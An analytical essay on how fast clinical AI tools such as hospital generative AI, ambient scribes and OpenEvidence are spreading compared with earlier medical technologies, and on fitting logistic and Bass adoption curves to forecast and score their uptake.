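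Doctors had dictation software for 25 years without handing their notes over to it, probably because they had to dictate in full sentences and correct the errors. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Change management* (2026) quotes the physician Robert Wachter on how suddenly the digital scribe went from unready to something every doctor wanted. If a product has to reach a certain quality before it is worth using, demand can build up for years and then produce a very steep adoption curve. Such a curve shows how much doctors disliked typing notes, but it is weaker evidence about how they will receive AI that solves a less annoying problem.

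The 10-to-90 time avoids most of these arguments because it starts at the 10% mark, but it can be calculated only if someone was counting adoption at that point. Where early counts are missing, a forecaster can compare how long two technologies took to cover the same later range, such as 30% to 60%.

### How fast earlier technologies spread

The figures below come from sources of uneven quality. The gallbladder surgery figures come from a 1992 panel of the US National Institutes of Health, the mammography figures from Medicare claims, and the telehealth figures from the AMA's earlier surveys of digital tools. The figure for Epocrates, a drug reference for doctors' handheld computers, comes from the company that sold it.

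| Technology | What is counted | 10-to-90 time, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline, four Illinois cities, from 1953 | General practitioners who had prescribed it once | About 1.5 years |
| New drugs, Australia, 1992–2009 | Monthly prescriptions | About 6 years for a typical drug, 1 year for rofecoxib |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery, US, from 1988 | Share of gallbladder removals | 0% to about 80% in four years |
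| MRI, US, 1983–1993 | Spread of scanners | At least 8 years |
| Computer-aided mammography, US, from 1998 | Share of Medicare screening mammograms | 0% to about 74% in ten years |
| EHRs, US | Hospitals with a basic EHR; office doctors with any EHR | About 8 years; about 15 years |
| Telehealth, US | Physicians who held video or other remote visits | 28% in 2019 to 80% in 2022 |
| Epocrates, US, from 1999 | Physicians using it, by the company's count | 0% to about half in 12 years |

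Some of these times are estimates. In the tetracycline data, about 11% of the doctors who had not yet prescribed the drug started prescribing it each month. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of doctors takes about a year and a half. The EHR times are based on a ceiling of 100%, and the estimate for office doctors also relies on extending the curve back a few years before the federal series begins. If MRI spread in a straight line for ten years without levelling off, the middle 80% of its rise must have taken at least eight years.

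Dunn and colleagues measured how long drugs in Australia took to go from their first subsidised prescription to 95% of their peak monthly volume. The median was 8.2 years, and the middle half of the drugs took between 4.9 and 12.1 years. Their published curves imply that a typical drug took about six years to go from 10% to 90% of its peak volume. Prescriptions can keep rising long after every doctor has tried a drug, so counting the doctors who had prescribed it would give shorter times. These figures are therefore more comparable to the number of questions doctors ask a chatbot than to the number of doctors who ask them.

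Similar products can spread at very different speeds. Fluvastatin and atorvastatin both lower cholesterol, and the same doctors in the same country could prescribe either, yet fluvastatin took 1.8 years to reach 95% of its peak and atorvastatin took 13.4. Neither drug type nor order of market entry explained such differences across the study. A forecaster who models AI adoption on a single past technology could easily be off severalfold.

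The same pair shows that a short 10-to-90 time is not always a sign of success. Fluvastatin reached its peak quickly partly because that peak was low, less than a twentieth of atorvastatin's. An AI tool would also have a short 10-to-90 time if enthusiasts adopted it within two years and adoption then stalled.

Limited supply can also slow adoption. *Adoption of telemedicine*, a review, cites a study of the first four years of computed tomography and MRI in the United States, when hospitals ordered scanners faster than manufacturers could build them. The straight line for MRI may therefore reflect factory output in its early years, much as the late start of hybrid corn in Alabama reflected the work of seed breeders. Software companies can supply new customers almost immediately, so some of AI's speed advantage over scanners comes from easier supply rather than greater demand from doctors.

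Telehealth is the outlier in the table. Federal analysts found that remote visits rose from 0.1% of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, then fell back as clinics reopened. The technology had existed for years, but its use jumped when patients could not come in and Medicare started paying for visits from home. Clinicians can adopt software this fast when they have no alternative, so telehealth is a poor model for predicting how fast they will adopt optional tools.

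### Tetracycline and the drug representatives

Why a past technology spread fast matters as much as how fast it spread, because the cause may be absent the next time. The tetracycline study is the best-known attempt to find such a cause in medicine. It began as market research for Pfizer, which wanted to know whether to keep advertising a new drug in JAMA. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel turned it into a study of how doctors influence one another.

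In their 1966 book *Medical Innovation*, Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that tetracycline had spread through doctors' networks of colleagues. Interviewers had asked 228 doctors in four cities to name up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they asked for advice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug. Other researchers used the data for decades to test theories of social influence.

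In their 2001 reanalysis, Van den Bulte and Lilien first reproduced that result. When they left marketing out of the model, doctors whose contacts had all adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of starting it in a given month as doctors with no such contacts. This effect vanished when they accounted for advertising, which they measured by counting advertising pages in three magazines that many doctors read. They assumed that a quarter of the advertising's effect wore off each month, the rate that fitted the data best. Lederle's advertising had a statistically significant effect, while its rivals' did not.

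The doctors' answers partly support the case for marketing. 52% named a sales representative as their first source of information about the drug, and only 10% named a colleague. But for their last source before prescribing it, 5% named a representative and 28% a colleague. Doctors may have learned from marketing that the drug existed, and colleagues may then have reassured some of them. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their model treats hearing about a drug and deciding to use it as a single step, so it could miss a weaker influence late in the process.

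Lederle's advertising increased over the same months as the number of adopters, and the two measures are strongly correlated, so these data cannot fully separate the effect of advertising from that of colleagues. The reanalysis shows that the data do not prove colleagues' influence, but it does not rule that influence out.

Other research on the question is divided. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) had already concluded from the same data that contagion, the spread of a behaviour from one person to another, was not the main driver of tetracycline's adoption. Studies of later drugs have found more evidence of contagion. In the review *Factors affecting the uptake of new medicines*, five of six eligible studies found that doctors influenced one another, even after controlling for many other factors. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, which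 studied physicians in Manhattan, found that both marketing and colleagues influenced adoption. It estimated the "social multiplier" of marketing, the extra effect that comes through colleagues, at about 11%.

The same ambiguity affects accounts of AI adoption. Canadian Healthcare Technology attributes the spread of tools like OpenEvidence to recommendations between peers, which may be right, but doctors were also reading about AI in those years. Dunn and colleagues likewise infer from the shape of their curves that social contagion was the stronger force for 84 of the 103 drugs, but the shape alone cannot establish this. Anyone building a comparison set should note how heavily each technology was promoted, and use tetracycline as a model only for AI products with comparable publicity.

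### Where the 17 years come from

People who argue that medicine changes slowly most often cite the claim that research takes 17 years to reach practice. If medical technologies normally took that long to spread, a tool that reached most hospitals in three years would have spread exceptionally fast.

The 17-year figure comes from Balas and Boren's 2000 article *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They combined separate studies of different stages, such as the wait for publication and the time before a finding appears in textbooks. They also estimated how quickly use had grown for nine procedures supported by trials, including flu vaccination, mammography and foot care for people with diabetes, by dividing each procedure's rate of use at the time by the number of years since its landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, reaching 50% use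 would take 15.6 years.

That average covers very different cases. By the same method, cholesterol screening would take about eight years to reach 50%, while clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks would take 45. The method assumes that use rises in a straight line from zero. One of the dates also looks wrong. The article dates the diabetic foot care trial to 1993, but the paper it cites for that trial appeared in 1989. Using the earlier date adds about a year to the result.

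Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. The figure of 17 years appeared in three sources, but each measured something different. Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to use in practice. Another study traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of research papers. The third source gave a range of 10 to 17 years for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues also noted that one stage in Balas and Boren's total was estimated to take 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

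The 17-year figure spread quickly. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential American report on the quality of care, repeated it within a year as "about 15 to 20 years". In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) counted 2,237 citations of Balas and Boren's article by April 2025. They examined 135 papers that had cited it since the start of 2024. Of these, 77 gave the 17-year figure and another 28 used the article to support the general point that change takes too long.

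Delays of this length do occur. *So what?*, a paper on research into how health services change, cites a newer study in which five cancer-control practices took 13 to 21 years to get from publication to implementation, with an average of 15.

Even so, 17 years is the wrong comparison for AI because it is measured from the research. Many AI tools reached clinicians before a landmark trial of them was published, so by Balas and Boren's method the count has not started. Their time from launch to wide use should be compared with the same interval for other products, which was under two years for tetracycline. Balas and Boren's nine procedures also differ from software in that vaccination and screening depend on patients turning up, so even a fully convinced doctor can have a low rate of use.

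### The case that AI breaks the pattern

The best evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from hospitals. Richwine and colleagues write that generative AI has outpaced even the spread of EHRs between 2011 and 2014, when hospitals were collecting large federal payments. Comparing the two technologies over the same range of adoption supports this. Generative AI inside the EHR went from 31.5% to 61% of hospitals in about a year, while basic EHRs took nearly two years, from early 2011 to early 2013, to make the same gain. If tools outside the EHR are included, 77% of hospitals had generative AI less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

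The comparison favours the EHR by using the fastest years of a subsidised curve, but it also favours AI because the test for having a basic EHR was much stricter. Nobody knows how many hospitals would count as AI adopters if the AHA required, say, five generative uses running in at least one unit. Hospitals that used generative AI reported an average of 4.1 such uses out of eight, so a stricter test would exclude many of them, though probably not enough to make AI adoption slower than EHR adoption.

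In Harvard Medical School's account of the JAMA study, corresponding author Anupam Jena similarly contrasts the dramatic speed of OpenEvidence's growth among individual clinicians with the adoption of EHRs, which was slow and "only really occurred after government regulation". The remark about regulation is too strong for doctors' offices, where adoption was well under way before HITECH. But the contrast in speed is sound, since office doctors took four years to go from 21% to 42% with any EHR, whereas OpenEvidence went from a few hundred monthly users to about 41% of US physicians in two and a half years.

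Someone who accepts this reading can discount the example of fast-spreading drugs, since a doctor who already prescribes three antibiotics can prescribe a new one with little extra effort. AI changes how clinicians write notes and look things up, and no other information technology in the table spread as fast without a pandemic. Keyhole surgery is harder to discount, because surgeons had to learn a new operation and were still using it for most gallbladder removals within about four years.

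*Change management* takes the argument furthest. It argues that Rogers's model was right about almost everything in digital health but is wrong about generative AI. It cites a survey in which 28% of Canadian physicians had adopted AI scribes by the end of 2025, and OpenEvidence's claim that 34% were using its product two months later. In the paper's account, clinicians downloaded an app, often before the IT department knew, and adopted it as they would a journal subscription.

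A product that is free to try, fits existing habits and gives a visible result the same day has most of the features that Rogers expected to speed adoption. The Canadian evidence is what he would have predicted for a free app, and it counts against the belief that digital health tools always need years of managed change.

### The case that AI fits the pattern

The other reading is that AI spread quickly because it built on what hospitals already had. Hospitals that adopted generative AI in 2025 already had the computers, digital records and trained staff that an EHR requires, and hospitals with Epic's system were more likely than others to adopt it. On this view, an AI feature should be compared with earlier features that hospitals added to systems they owned.

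Computer-aided mammography, the closest example in the table, weakens that comparison because it did not spread especially fast. It was also software that helped doctors with existing work, and Medicare paid extra for it, yet it took about ten years to reach three-quarters of screening mammograms. However, many clinics were still using film when it arrived, so the equipment it needed was only partly in place. The installed base also cannot fully explain the adoption of generative AI, since 85% of the hospitals using it had at least one tool from a company other than their EHR vendor.

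The order in which hospitals have adopted AI resembles that of past technologies much more than the speed does. *Adoption of telemedicine* summarises Russell's study of five technologies that spread through US hospitals between 1953 and 1974, including intensive care units and recovery rooms for surgical patients. Larger hospitals started adopting them earlier and moved faster. Russell also found that hospitals took up attractive technologies as quickly as heavy industry did, which is evidence against the idea that medicine is always slow.

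AI has followed the same order. According to Healthcare Dive, 86% of US hospitals that belonged to a health system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among urban hospitals, 81% used it, compared with 56% of rural ones. In the 2025 survey, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to use predictive AI and 11 points more likely to use generative AI, after adjustment for other differences.

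Use of generative AI may depend less on a hospital's size and money than use of predictive AI does. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a gap that could be due to chance. Richwine and colleagues suggest that tools such as scribes depend less on well-organised data. But most differences between kinds of hospital were statistically similar for the two kinds of AI, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of a new pattern.

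The two readings can both be true of adoption so far. Generative AI can spread unusually fast because earlier spending removed the obstacles, and still reach large hospitals first. But the two readings lead to different forecasts. If the speed comes from AI itself, future AI tools should spread quickly even when they are expensive, need new equipment or require several departments to change how they work. If it comes from low prices and existing systems, those tools should spread about as slowly as older technologies with the same demands. The four kinds of AI now in use differ enough in these respects to allow an early test.

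### A separate answer for each kind of AI

**Predictive AI** has followed the pattern of older hospital technologies. It had been in hospitals for at least a decade by 2025, and its share stayed about flat in the latest year. It needs good data, a committee and continuing checks, and the hospitals with the most of these have led adoption. It runs on the same EHRs as generative AI, often at little extra cost, so having the system installed is evidently not enough to make a tool spread fast; clinicians also have to want it. A forecaster should start from the slower hospital technologies in the table, which have 10-to-90 times of eight years or more.

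**Ambient documentation** spread quickly among hospitals, but its pace among doctors looks ordinary. It reached 73% of hospitals within about five years of the first product and about two years of the better ones, faster than any other technology in the table that an organisation had to buy. In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 13% in August 2023 to 28% in January 2026, or about 6 percentage points a year. Basic EHRs spread among office doctors at almost exactly that pace between 2008 and 2011.

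Some of the 13% in 2023 were probably using older software, so use of the new scribes must have grown somewhat faster. The contrast with the hospital figure is still large. Hospitals have signed contracts at record speed, but their doctors are taking up the tools about as fast as earlier doctors took up computerised records. Forecasts of how many notes AI will write should use the slower curve for doctors.

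**Clinical question-answering tools** are the strongest case of clinical AI spreading faster than past technologies, at least compared with earlier software. Like OpenEvidence, Epocrates was a reference tool that doctors chose for themselves, and by its maker's count it took about 12 years to reach half of US physicians. OpenEvidence passed that level in two and a half years. Part of the difference is that early Epocrates users needed a handheld computer, while nearly every doctor in 2024 already had a phone.

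OpenEvidence has spread quickly compared with drugs, but not at an unprecedented rate. Tetracycline reached 87% of the doctors in its study within 17 months, while OpenEvidence reached 56% in 30. The comparison favors tetracycline, because those doctors were general practitioners who treated infections all the time, whereas the 56% is a share of all physicians, including specialists with little use for a chatbot. Even so, the best comparisons for these tools are free or cheap products that one doctor could try on one patient, and their 10-to-90 times range from about one year to six.

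No adoption data for image-reading software are good enough to establish how fast it is spreading compared with past technologies. Computer-aided mammography, which took about ten years to reach three-quarters of its market, is the obvious starting point for a comparison. The new software should be faster to install because hospitals now have digital images. But most of it lacks the extra payment that Medicare provided for computer-aided mammography, which should reduce the number of hospitals that buy it.

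## Fitting an adoption curve and testing the forecast

To turn a past 10-to-90 time into a forecast, a forecaster needs a current adoption figure, a ceiling and an equation, usually the logistic equation or the Bass model. Both produce S-curves, and a calculator is enough to fit either model to two or three years of data. Researchers have used the Bass model to forecast the spread of EHRs, which provides some evidence of how accurate forecasts from early data are.

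### The logistic curve

The logistic equation gives the share of adopters at any time:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, measured in years. K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling. "Exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The same curve follows from a rule about speed:

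growth in F per year = r × F × (1 − F/K)

When there are few adopters, the last bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows exponentially at rate r. As F approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

The equation assumes that K and r never change and that nobody stops using the technology. It also makes the curve symmetrical, so going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes as long as going from 50% to 90%. It cannot explain how adoption begins, because growth is zero when F is zero.

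The curve can be fitted by hand using the odds F / (K − F), the number of adopters divided by the number of people who will eventually adopt but have not yet. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of these odds rises by r every year. Between 10% and 90% of the ceiling, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so the 10-to-90 time is ln(81) / r, or about 4.39 / r.

### Two hospital surveys and an unknown ceiling

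Generative AI inside the EHR is a convenient case because the AHA has measured it twice, about a year apart. Everson and colleagues found it in 31.5% of US hospitals in 2024, and the comparable figure from Richwine and colleagues for 2025 is 61%.

Suppose every hospital will eventually adopt the technology, so K is 100%. The odds of adoption were 31.5/68.5, or 0.46, in 2024 and 61/39, or 1.56, in 2025. The natural logarithms of these odds are −0.78 and 0.45. Their difference gives an r of about 1.22 a year, so the 10-to-90 time is about 3.6 years. On this curve, hospitals passed 10% in spring 2023 and will pass 90% around the end of 2026.

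If the forecaster instead uses the 77% headline figure for 2025, which also counts tools outside the EHR, r rises to 1.99 and the 10-to-90 time falls by more than a third, to 2.2 years. This drop comes from comparing figures that use different definitions.

The ceiling has a similar effect, and its value is unknown. In 2024, 32% of hospitals reported that they neither used generative AI in the EHR nor planned to. If nearly all of them never adopted it, the ceiling would be somewhere above 65%.

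| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per year | 10-to-90 time | Forecast for mid-2026 | Forecast for mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.22 | 3.6 years | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 1.36 | 3.2 years | 80% | 87% |
| 80% | 1.60 | 2.7 years | 75% | 79% |
| 65% | 2.79 | 1.6 years | 65% | 65% |

All four curves pass exactly through both survey results, because two points are just enough to fix r and t₀ once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling. The two surveys therefore can't be used to choose between the curves. A short 10-to-90 time is also ambiguous. In the table, the curve with the shortest time is the one on which adoption has almost finished and a third of hospitals never adopt.

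Sampling error matters less than the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, and counting each hospital as a separate decision, the sampling range for the time from 10% to 90% adoption is about 3.3 to 4.0 years. The true range is wider because hospital systems often decide for all their members at once.

One way to check the curve is to extend it back to the day ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when hardly any products put a language model in the EHR. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve implies that 6% of hospitals already had one. The figure is 4% with an 80% ceiling and less than 1% with a 65% ceiling. This could be weak evidence for a lower ceiling, but it is more likely that early growth was not logistic, because vendors released the feature to many hospitals at about the same time.

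A third survey will allow an estimate of the ceiling. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are three results at equal intervals, the logistic curve through them has the ceiling

K = (1/F₁ + 1/F₃ − 2/F₂) / (1/(F₁F₃) − 1/F₂²)

A 2026 result of 75% would give a ceiling of about 80%, while 72% would give 75% and 78% would give 85%. An error of three points in one survey therefore changes the estimated ceiling by about five points, and the two earlier surveys also have errors.

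### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the other common equation in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer goods. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review it and its many descendants. Its rule about speed is

growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters, so it always ends at 100%. Multiplying it by m, the number of people who will ever adopt, gives a head count. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people who have not adopted do so regardless of what others have done, for example because of advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. If t is the time since launch, the solution is

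F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × exp(−(p + q)t))

Adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p) / (p + q), which is 7.7 years after launch when p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. If p is larger than q, adoption is fastest on the first day, as with some new drugs. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic one with r equal to q, and adoption can't begin unless the model starts with some adopters.

*Evaluating the Applications of Health Information Technologies in China* lists nine key assumptions behind the model, including that the market potential stays constant over time. This assumption is doubtful for AI products, because each update can make them useful to new groups of doctors.

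Langrené and colleagues describe some extensions that relax these assumptions. Bass and colleagues later multiplied the growth rate by a factor that depends on changes in price. A discount then speeds adoption along the same curve. This version can represent a subsidy that brings purchases forward, but not one that attracts buyers who would otherwise never have bought, because the ceiling on adoption doesn't change.

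A version by Guarnera and Sebastiani subtracts users who quit. If a fraction μ of users quits each year and p is close to zero, adoption levels off at 1 − μ/q of the market. With q at 1 and a fifth of users quitting each year, that is 80%. If an AI scribe stalls at 80% of doctors, the cause may therefore be turnover among users rather than a fifth of doctors refusing to try it.

Niu's version of the Bass model treats each adoption as a chance event and matches the smooth Bass curve only when there are very many possible adopters. A million doctors come closer to meeting that condition than a few hundred hospital systems do.

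#### Reading p and q

The Bass model gives nearly the same forecast for hospitals as the logistic. Fitting it to the two AHA results, with a ceiling of 100% and time measured from ChatGPT's release, gives p = 0.11, q = 0.99, a 10-to-90 time of 3.5 years and a forecast of 83% for mid-2026. Measuring time from mid-2023, when products for the EHR were beginning to appear, changes p to 0.29 and q to 0.59, but the 10-to-90 time is still 3.5 years and the forecast falls only to 81%.

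So the choice of equation matters much less here than the choice of ceiling. But moving the launch date by about seven months nearly tripled p and cut q by 40%, without any change in how hospitals behaved. Anyone who read q as a measure of how much hospitals copy each other would therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same two surveys, depending on the launch date used.

Published estimates have the same weakness. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* fitted a Bass model to eight stages of EHR development. The estimate of q was practically zero for stages 1, 2 and 6, but 0.505 for stage 4. It is hard to believe that hospitals copied each other in adopting stage 4 but not stages 1, 2 or 6.

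*Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* found a much larger imitation coefficient, q, for American hospitals than for Chinese ones. But the American data run from 2008 to 2017, and the basic Bass equation has no term for financial incentives. If HITECH payments made hospitals adopt faster in the middle of the curve, much of that increase would be included in q. The model fitted nearly all the groups of hospitals closely, but a close fit does not rule out this error.

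For forecasting, p and q are most useful as a compact record of how fast past technologies spread. In *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006) cite earlier estimates of q of 0.510 for ultrasound imaging and 0.738 for mammography, both with p of 0.000 to three decimals. With p that small, the logistic shortcut works and gives 10-to-90 times of about 8.6 years for ultrasound and 6 years for mammography. Both times are longer than the hospital AI curve's at any ceiling in the table.

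### What goes wrong with early data

Forecasters who estimate the adoption ceiling from the data usually get one that is too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien noted in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) that the estimated ceiling is often close to the level of adoption in the last year of data, whichever year that is.

They first took twelve real innovations and refitted the Bass model as each new observation arrived. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated market ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. They then simulated data from a Bass process, so the model was correct by construction, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In realistic conditions, the method could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

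Suppose a tool will eventually reach 90% of doctors, with a 10-to-90 time of ten years. Errors of that size would produce a forecast of 72% and, if p is small, a 10-to-90 time of under eight years. The forecaster would wrongly report both that the tool is spreading unusually fast and that it will soon stop spreading.

The bias arises because early data contain too little information to estimate all the unknowns. A fast curve with a low ceiling and a slower curve with a high one look almost alike until they begin to bend. The bias is worse when the data are noisy, the series is short, or adoption is still far from its ceiling. Adding parameters does not help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

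*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about S-curves in general, including those for epidemics and populations. These curves often fit past data impressively, but they tend to predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth is fastest, to after it. Data from the growth phase reveal little about the force that will eventually slow it. If the hospital ceiling is 100%, the inflection point is at 50%, and the AHA has one result on each side of it, which helps but hardly covers the range.

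*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) showed that the estimate of q can drift in either direction as data arrive. It rises if possible adopters differ from each other more than the Bass model assumes, and falls if they differ less. An early forecaster doesn't know which case applies, so there is no standard correction for the drift.

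Forecasters who distrust the data and rely on judgement can also predict a plateau too early. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how official forecasters predicted year after year that solar power installations would level off, while installations kept growing. Growth that follows an S-curve must slow eventually, but that doesn't justify forecasting that it will slow next year.

### The EHR forecasts

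In April 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of EHRs nationwide within ten years. Ford and colleagues asked whether doctors in practices of ten or fewer, whom they expected to be among the last to adopt, would meet that deadline.

They had figures for only three years, 2001 to 2003, and the last, 18.3%, was the average of four surveys. They used a spreadsheet to find values of p and q that fit each figure to within half a percentage point, then made optimistic and conservative versions by raising or lowering the figures by one standard deviation. They did not estimate a ceiling, so they avoided the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien had described.

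They concluded that the goal was out of reach. The three curves flattened out around 2024, at 95%, 90% and 87% of doctors. A logistic curve drawn from 18.3% in 2003 to the middle figure of 90% in 2024 passes through about 60% in 2014, which gives a rough idea of what they expected by Bush's deadline.

Federal surveys are an imperfect test of the forecast because they cover office doctors in practices of all sizes. In these surveys, 83% of doctors had some kind of EHR in 2014 and 95% did in 2024. The long-run forecast was therefore about right, and Ford and colleagues were right that adoption would not be universal by 2014. But adoption that year was about 20 percentage points above the interpolated curve.

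Part of that gap exists because small practices adopted later than large ones, though they also moved quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *Smaller, physician-owned practices struggle to adopt IT* reports on a study in which the share of small practices working only on paper fell from 66.8% to 32.3% between two surveys.

HITECH, which Congress passed three years after the forecast, can explain at most part of the miss. In 2008, before the law, 42% of office doctors already had an EHR, compared with 35% on the interpolated curve. The odds of having one had been growing by about 28% a year since 2004, while the forecast implied about 19%. Three survey results from consecutive years, each with an error of a percentage point or two, were too few to estimate a growth rate precisely when adoption was still below 20%.

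Ford, Mennemeyer and colleagues (2014) revisited the question using several kinds of curve in *Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption*. They found that the subsidies had encouraged primary care doctors to adopt, but unevenly across types of provider. This agrees with the modest effect that the federal figures suggest for doctors' offices.

The 2006 paper usefully warned that adoption might advance in leaps instead of along a smooth curve. It also warned, for sensible reasons, that even the conservative forecast might be too high because the surveys behind it probably overstated EHR use. That forecast turned out to be too low.

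HITECH had a larger effect on hospitals, where extrapolating the trend from before the payments would have missed the 2015 adoption figure by 40 percentage points. The Congressional Budget Office's forecast accounted for the law but was still too low. By 2014, adoption of basic EHRs had passed the level the office had forecast for 2019.

Expert opinion was no better, though the size of its error is hard to determine. In *Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, a panel of 40 chief information officers answered repeated rounds of questions, and most expected 40 to 49% of "providers" to use EHRs by 2014. That year, 76% of hospitals and 51% of office doctors had a basic EHR. The forecast was nearly right if the panel meant doctors, but about 30 points too low if it meant hospitals.

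A more recent forecast is also hard to score. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* used data from 2006 to 2014 to predict that most hospitals would be in one of the three most advanced stages by 2020, but would not reach the last stage, in which they no longer use paper charts, until 2035. The forecast assumed no new incentives and no dramatic technical advance, and the paper gave effective AI as an example of such an advance. Hospitals now have generative AI, so if most go paperless before 2035, that will be weak evidence about whether the curve was sound.

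### Forecasts from stated plans

Surveys of intentions can forecast adoption without a fitted curve. In the AHA's 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals already used generative AI in the EHR and another 24.7% planned to start within a year, which gives a forecast of 56% for 2025. The actual figure was 61%, so the forecast was about five points too low. Comparing it with the broader 77% figure would wrongly put the shortfall at 21 points.

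An error of five points is good for this kind of forecast. Suppose a forecaster had started from the 2024 figure and assumed that AI would spread as fast as electronic health records (EHRs) did. Using the time hospital EHRs took to go from 10% to 90% adoption, the forecaster would have predicted 44% for 2025. Using the time for EHRs in doctors' offices, the prediction would have been 38%. The hospitals had an advantage over this forecaster because they knew which contracts they were about to sign.

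The forecast looks less accurate when judged at the end of 2025. Everson and colleagues interpreted the plans to mean that half of hospitals would use generative AI by then. The AHA's survey had its midpoint in July and closed in October. The logistic curves estimate that the share was between 64% and 73% at the end of December, depending on the ceiling.

A national total can also be about right even if many individual plans fail. At least one in nine hospitals with no plan to adopt in the coming year must have done so anyway, and more if some planners did not follow through. The plans were concentrated in for-profit hospitals, 51% of which planned to adopt. These made up about 14% of the hospitals but more than a quarter of the planned growth. A few large chains could therefore have changed the national forecast by several percentage points.

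The AHA asked hospitals about their plans again in 2025. Those answers would provide a comparable forecast for 2026 and a second test of whether hospitals understate what they will do.

#### What physicians expected for 2026

In early 2026, the AMA asked physicians when they expected to start using each kind of AI. It reports the share who were already using it or expected to by the end of the year, but only among physicians who considered that use relevant to their practice, so the figures are too high for physicians as a whole. The table converts them to shares of all physicians, assuming 80% considered each use relevant, and compares them with a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% drawn through the AMA's last two surveys.

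| Use of AI | All physicians, January 2026 | Expected by end of 2026, if relevant | Converted to all physicians | Logistic trend for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 39% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% | 65% | 52% | 40% |
| Chart summaries | 28% | 64% | 51% | 47% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 28% | 61% | 49% | 34% |
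| Assistive diagnosis | 17% | 45% | 36% | 22% |

Physicians expected every use to grow more than it would on the recent trend, except research summaries, which they expected to grow less. The gap was largest for billing codes, charts and visit notes, where use had risen by 7 points in the previous 14 months and physicians' plans implied a rise of about 21 points in the next 11 months.

A likely reason is that physicians who want a research chatbot already have one, while those waiting for an employer to buy an ambient scribe may name a date their employer doesn't know about. If so, the trend is the safer forecast for visit documentation, and physicians' plans are better treated as a sign of demand. Hospitals' plans predicted adoption well partly because the people answering were close to budget decisions.

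Physicians' expectations run to the end of December 2026, so we can check them against the AMA's next survey. We can already partly check the row on summarising research using OpenEvidence's logs, from which about 41% of physicians appear to have used that product in June 2026. Other tools also summarise research, so total use by then was probably higher, which is compatible with either forecast.

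All the forecasts that can be scored so far were too low for the dates in the table, at least on the most natural reading of each.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, small practices | About 60% in 2014, by interpolation | 83% of all office doctors had any EHR |
| Panel of information officers | 40–49% of providers in 2014 | 76% of hospitals and 51% of office doctors had a basic EHR |
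| Congressional Budget Office, with HITECH | 70% of hospitals in 2019 | 84% had a basic EHR by 2015 |
| Hospitals' own plans for generative AI in the EHR | 56% in 2025 | 61% |

Adding a few points to every AI forecast on this basis would be a mistake, because three of the four cases concern the same technology and HITECH affected all three. Few researchers also score forecasts for products that disappeared, and those forecasts were presumably too high.

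### Making a forecast that can be scored

AI for visit documentation is a good case for a full forecast because it is spreading at very different speeds depending on whether one counts hospitals or physicians. The first step is to write down what the forecast counts, on what date, and who will publish the result. This forecast counts the share of US physicians who tell the AMA in January 2028 that they use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share was 28% in January 2026.

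The next step is to calculate a forecast for every combination of several ceilings and several past speeds. The odds rise 81-fold over the 10-to-90 time, so if that time is T years, they grow by a factor of 81^(2/T) in two years. The factor is 9 when T is four, which is close to the pace of generative AI in hospitals. It is 3 when T is eight, the pace of hospital EHRs, and 1.8 when T is fifteen, the pace of EHRs in doctors' offices.

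| Ceiling | 10-to-90 time of 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of physicians | 46% | 40% | 35% |
| 70% of physicians | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| 90% of physicians | 72% | 52% | 40% |

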